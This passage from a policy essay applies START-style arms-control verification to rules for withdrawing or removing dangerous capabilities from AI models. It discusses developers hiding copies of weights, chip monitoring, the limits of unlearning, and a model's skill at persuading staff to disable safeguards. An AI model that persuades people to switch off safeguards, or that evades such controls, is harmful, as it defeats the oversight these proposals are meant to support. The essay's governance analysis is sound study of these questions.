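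The New START approach suits an emergency withdrawal. If a model is found breaking into hospital networks, a government needs it off the market that day, and a restoration test would take weeks. The government only has to confirm that the service has stopped. Easy reversal is an advantage because the alarm may be false or the developer may fix the fault. Fable 5 was back in use about a month after the US government withdrew it. The order could lapse after, say, 90 days unless the government opened a full removal case.

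A lasting ban needs START's approach if restoring the capability even once could do irreversible harm, as with help in making a biological weapon. That approach matters less when the harm comes from serving millions of requests. The Dutch ban on Grok's undressing images can work through continuing tests and daily fines, because a short lapse does limited damage and outsiders can see the results.

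Such a ban should also specify how it can end. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, including START, includes conditions for ending it completely. Finke proposes a fixed initial period, after which a new expert organization would set conditions for relaxing the limits. A removal rule could likewise let a developer restore a skill once defenses against its misuse had improved enough.

For a mutual limit between rival governments, the best approach seems to be to count only the models in use and require a minimum restoration time for all others. Each side would probably want to keep a reserve, as the United States did under New START, in case the other cheated, so neither is likely to agree to destroy its old models. The minimum restoration time would prevent either side from bringing back its reserve before the other had time to respond.

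### Can anyone count a capability?

One could object to the comparison with START because a capability, unlike a warhead, isn't a physical object. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful behavior in advance, and reading a model's internal workings doesn't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even with secure, authentic tests, because the science of testing AI is still young.

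START's negotiators faced a similar problem and solved it by agreeing on how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile or bomber. An AI removal rule could use scores on an agreed test in the same way, even if the test measured the underlying skill imperfectly.

This answers only part of the objection. When START's numbers were wrong, they were usually too high, which was the safer error, whereas a test score can be too low. The draft counts the highest score anyone obtains, which reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

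Some researchers recommend shared norms, openness and networks of experts where formal verification fails, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of how writers on AI use nuclear history. These measures can help, but the Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of relying on them alone. The convention has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program in violation of it until defectors exposed the program.

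### Weights are easier to copy than platforms

A developer that secretly keeps a copy of its old weights can use that copy instead of restoring the capability. This is the weakest point of the comparison with START, and it affects every clause that relies on restoration being slow. In the example, Model B would deserve no credit if its developer had kept the original weights on a hidden disk.

The best reply is that weights can't be used without chips, which are physical, expensive and countable. Scher and colleagues would require a declared and monitored site for any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A developer could still hide a copy of the weights, but would have trouble offering it to the public.

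A small hidden group of chips could still run the old model for a few people. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. So chip monitoring could help enforce a rule against mass misuse, but it would not reliably stop a government that wanted the capability for its own small team.

### Skills that overlap

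Taking two warheads off a Minuteman III leaves its engines and guidance system as they were, but removing a skill from an AI model can damage its other skills. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) also warns that a model made to forget knowledge about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons may find new ways to make a dangerous substance, and that these methods may be harder to detect.

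*Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers could argue that a model is safe, treats erasure as useful when a task depends on particular facts, as building a biological weapon does. The skill of persuading an employee to switch off a safeguard doesn't depend on such facts, and it might be impossible to remove without harming the model's general reasoning.

A removal rule could therefore apply only to capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, and define them by tasks instead of facts. Examiners would then notice if the model could still do a task another way. The developer would get no credit for removing other capabilities and would have to restrict access to the model instead. START made a similar exception when it barred any downloading of heavy missiles.

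### Skills that also serve defense

A nuclear warhead has no peaceful use, but the ability to find flaws in software helps defenders repair them. A rule that removed this skill from every model could leave hospitals and power companies worse protected, especially against attackers who had models from elsewhere.

START's rules on bombers are more helpful here than its rules on missiles, because bombers can also carry nonnuclear weapons. Each side could convert nuclear bombers to carry only nonnuclear weapons, but the converted planes had to look different, had to use separate bases, and could not be converted back. Similarly, a developer could run an unedited model for approved defenders in a separate data center, and that model would count at its full baseline.

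This arrangement conflicts with the clause on retained copies. A developer running the unedited model can offer it to the public almost at once, so its edited version should not get full credit. A different organization could run the model for defenders, or the counterpart could drop the requirement that restoration be slow and check only what each data center serves. New START's approach therefore seems to suit cybersecurity better. START's approach is a better fit for biological weapons, since fewer people have a legitimate need for the dangerous knowledge.

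### From two governments to many companies

START's two parties inspected each other, and if one cheated, the other could put back its own warheads. An AI company has no right to inspect its regulator, and the regulator can't respond to cheating by building a forbidden model of its own.

A domestic regulator has other powers that neither side had under START. It can demand documents, take sworn statements, protect whistleblowers and impose fines. It also doesn't need the company's consent to settle a dispute, so the regulator could rule on disputes in place of the commission, and the company could appeal in court. In an agreement between governments, each state could sign and then bind its companies by law. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. After ratifying it, the United States passed a law in 1998 and issued regulations that made American companies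 comply.

The number of developers is a harder problem if some of them publish their models' weights. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Removing a capability from one company's model protects few people if anyone can download another model that has it. The rule would work best for capabilities that only a few models have, all with unpublished weights.

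Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. A first removal rule could likewise cover only the ability to help with biological weapons, in unpublished models from a few leading companies, and let examiners add other capabilities as their tests improved.
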